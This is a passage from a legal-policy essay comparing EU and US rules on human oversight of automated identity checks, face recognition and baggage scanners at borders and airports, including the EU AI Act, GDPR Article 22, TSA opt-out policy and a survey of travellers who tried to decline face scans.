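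The Act does not class ordinary document checks as remote identification. The text in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who she claims to be. A gate that compares a traveller with her passport therefore does not need two reviewers, and it does not need the oversight in Article 14 on this ground. A gate that searches a gallery of that day's passengers may also fall outside the category, because the traveller walks up and looks into the camera.

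That exclusion makes sense for a gate that sends unrecognised travellers to a staffed desk, but less sense for one that refuses them. A traveller who misses her flight is just as badly off whether the software compared her with one photograph or 10,000.

The European Commission lists four high-risk uses of AI in migration, asylum and border control, including polygraphs and similar tools. The AI Act would therefore regulate a successor to iBorderCtrl, not ban it. A supplier could meet the Act's human oversight requirement by letting a border guard overrule the software, even if neither the guard nor the software could tell when a traveller was lying.

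### Scanners follow a separate route

Article 14 does not apply directly to baggage and body scanners. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 102* adds one sentence to the EU's existing aviation security law. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes detailed rules for approving and using security equipment that contains AI. According to a recital quoted by Hannes Snellman, this should not interfere with the bodies that already test, approve and supervise such equipment.

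The Commission therefore has to consider human oversight when it next revises those rules, but because it only has to take oversight "into account", it could still decide that some bags need no human reviewer. The 2023 rules remain in force. They let airports clear some bags without human review but require another screening method after an explosives alarm. Screeners using newer cabin-baggage scanners therefore cannot simply cancel an explosives alarm, although Article 14 read alone might suggest that European law requires them to have that power.

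The most important parts of the AI Act do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include remote biometric identification, so the two-person check will not be compulsory before then. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU laws, but Article 14 will still not apply to airport scanners after that date because they follow a separate legal route.

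Some border systems have even longer to comply. Under a rule reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as the one that registers foreign travellers' entries and exits, have until the end of 2030 if they were in use before 2 August 2027.

### American rules can change without Congress

NewsNation's *Can you decline to have your photo taken at a TSA checkpoint?* reports that TSA's signs tell travellers they may decline the photograph, but this option is agency policy, not law. When three senators tried to make it law through an aviation bill, TSA opposed them, according to two people quoted in Politico's *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*. An agency that intends to keep the option gives up little by making it binding, so TSA's opposition is a reason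 not to treat the option as permanent.

The Department of Homeland Security also adopted a general rule, Directive 026-11, in 2023. It let US citizens decline face recognition for specific purposes outside law enforcement, and barred officials from taking enforcement action solely because of a match. The department removed the directive from its website in February 2025. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), citing PCLOB's report, notes that the department did not clarify whether the rules still applied. Officers may still be following them, but travellers could not be sure that the directive was in force.

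In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets broader duties for federal agencies that use AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and arrange suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

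Whether the memorandum covers a checkpoint depends again on the consequence. A non-match that sends a traveller to an officer is arguably not the principal basis for anything significant, but a gate that kept her from flying would clearly be covered. Unlike Article 14, the memorandum requires an agency to consider appeals as well as on-screen controls. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the duties for a particular use, and a later administration can withdraw the memorandum.

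Congress could settle these questions. Since 2019, members have introduced bills to pause or block TSA's use of face recognition until Congress authorises it, and others to require clearer consent and shorter storage. None had become law when the legal scholar McKenly Redmon reviewed them, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which Senators Jeff Merkley and John Kennedy introduced in May 2025, would give travellers a legal right to decline face recognition.

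Without a statute, a traveller might argue that the scan is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Redmon notes that courts often give agencies more leeway for routine security checks than they give the police, and that defenders of the scans point out that travellers can opt out. The constitutional case for face matching therefore depends partly on whether travellers can actually refuse.

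### Does declining a face scan work in practice?

The largest public collection of travellers' experiences comes from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that wants TSA to stop using face recognition. Buolamwini and colleagues analysed 420 survey responses about flights from 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. The League recruited respondents through its website, social media, email and newsletters, as part of a campaign that also told people they could decline face recognition.

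Of the 420, 411 said whether they had asked an officer to skip the scan.

| What the traveller reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Asked to decline, and succeeded | 195 |
| Asked to decline, and failed | 29 |
| Asked to decline, and was unsure of the result | 13 |
| Did not ask, because she did not know she could | 83 |
| Did not ask, because the scan came first | 48 |
| Did not ask, because she felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences | 35 |
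| Did not ask, and gave no such reason | 8 |

About 82% of those who asked to decline the scan were allowed to, though every such request should be honored. Most of the people who were scanned had never asked. 55% of respondents had seen no sign about declining, and only four people (1%) said an officer had asked for their consent. Among the 187 who had seen a sign, almost half felt they had not received clear information. In their comments, 29 people wrote that an officer had told them it was too late to decline, and 23 wrote that an officer had given them false information, for example that the scan was mandatory.

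These percentages do not represent American travellers in general. People who had a bad experience had more reason to fill in the survey, which probably inflates the share of refusals and hostile officers. The recruitment could also bias the results in TSA's favour, because followers of a campaign about declining face scans are more likely than other travellers to know they can decline and to insist on it. The share of ordinary travellers who never ask is therefore probably much higher than in the table.

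The survey is still good evidence that the option sometimes fails, because under TSA's policy none of the 29 unsuccessful requests should have failed. It also weakly supports Redmon's argument that travellers can often decline only in theory, but Redmon draws on the same group's accounts. TSA could measure the failure rate by sending test travellers through its checkpoints to decline the photograph. Its complaint records can't replace such a test, because its form had no category for complaints about face recognition. PCLOB found 97 complaints that mentioned the technology between May 2023 and February 2024.

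Declining a scan also gives a traveller less protection than an override would. She has to choose a human check before she knows the scan's result, and an officer may still doubt her identity. If she accepts the scan and the software fails to recognise her, she needs an officer who has the power to disregard the result, even if the scan was labelled optional.

### A person present, a person with power, or an appeal

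A legal requirement for "human involvement" can mean very different things. The weakest version requires only that a person be present. With TSA's Touchless ID, for example, software identifies the traveler and an officer lets them through. TSA spokesperson R. Carter Langston told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that users show only their face "and the officer just waves them right into the checkpoint".

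Article 14 requires more, because the overseer must be able to reverse the result. The judgment on passenger records goes further and requires a person to review every match and decide whether to reverse it. A right to contest an automated decision, as in Article 22, applies only after the decision. It can help a traveller challenge a lasting database entry, but Article 22 sets no deadline that would get her a human decision before her flight leaves, and the lawsuits over the No Fly List took years.

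The table applies the rules to the three ways a machine can act alone. Several answers are interpretations because no court has ruled on these exact cases.

| Rule | What it asks for | Automated referral | Automated clearance | Automated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Probably allowed if the check is brief | Largely unaffected | Prohibited without an exception and safeguards |
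| EU passenger records | A person reviews every match, and courts can review the system | Only after that review | Allowed, as only matches need a review | Prohibited |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A person able to reverse the result | Allowed | Allowed | Hard to reconcile with the power to override |
| AI Act, remote identification | Two people confirm each match | Only after both confirm, unless the exception applies | Allowed if there is no match | Only after both confirm, unless the exception applies |
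| EU aviation security rules | Depends on the equipment and the alarm | Required for explosives alarms on newer cabin-baggage scanners | Allowed with approved software | A screener rejects doubtful bags |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Suitable oversight, and an appeal where appropriate | Allowed | Allowed | Not banned, but subject to review and appeal |
| TSA's face-scan policy | An officer, and the option to decline | Allowed | Allowed, and close to current practice | Contrary to the promised alternative |

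The GDPR would be the main obstacle for a European airport that wanted a face-matching gate to refuse travellers, because the AI Act's two-person rule does not cover comparing a traveller's face with their own passport photo. The airport would need a law that authorised the refusals, protected travellers' rights and served a substantial public interest. An American agency would first have to drop its own policy of offering a manual check, which it could do without a vote in Congress.
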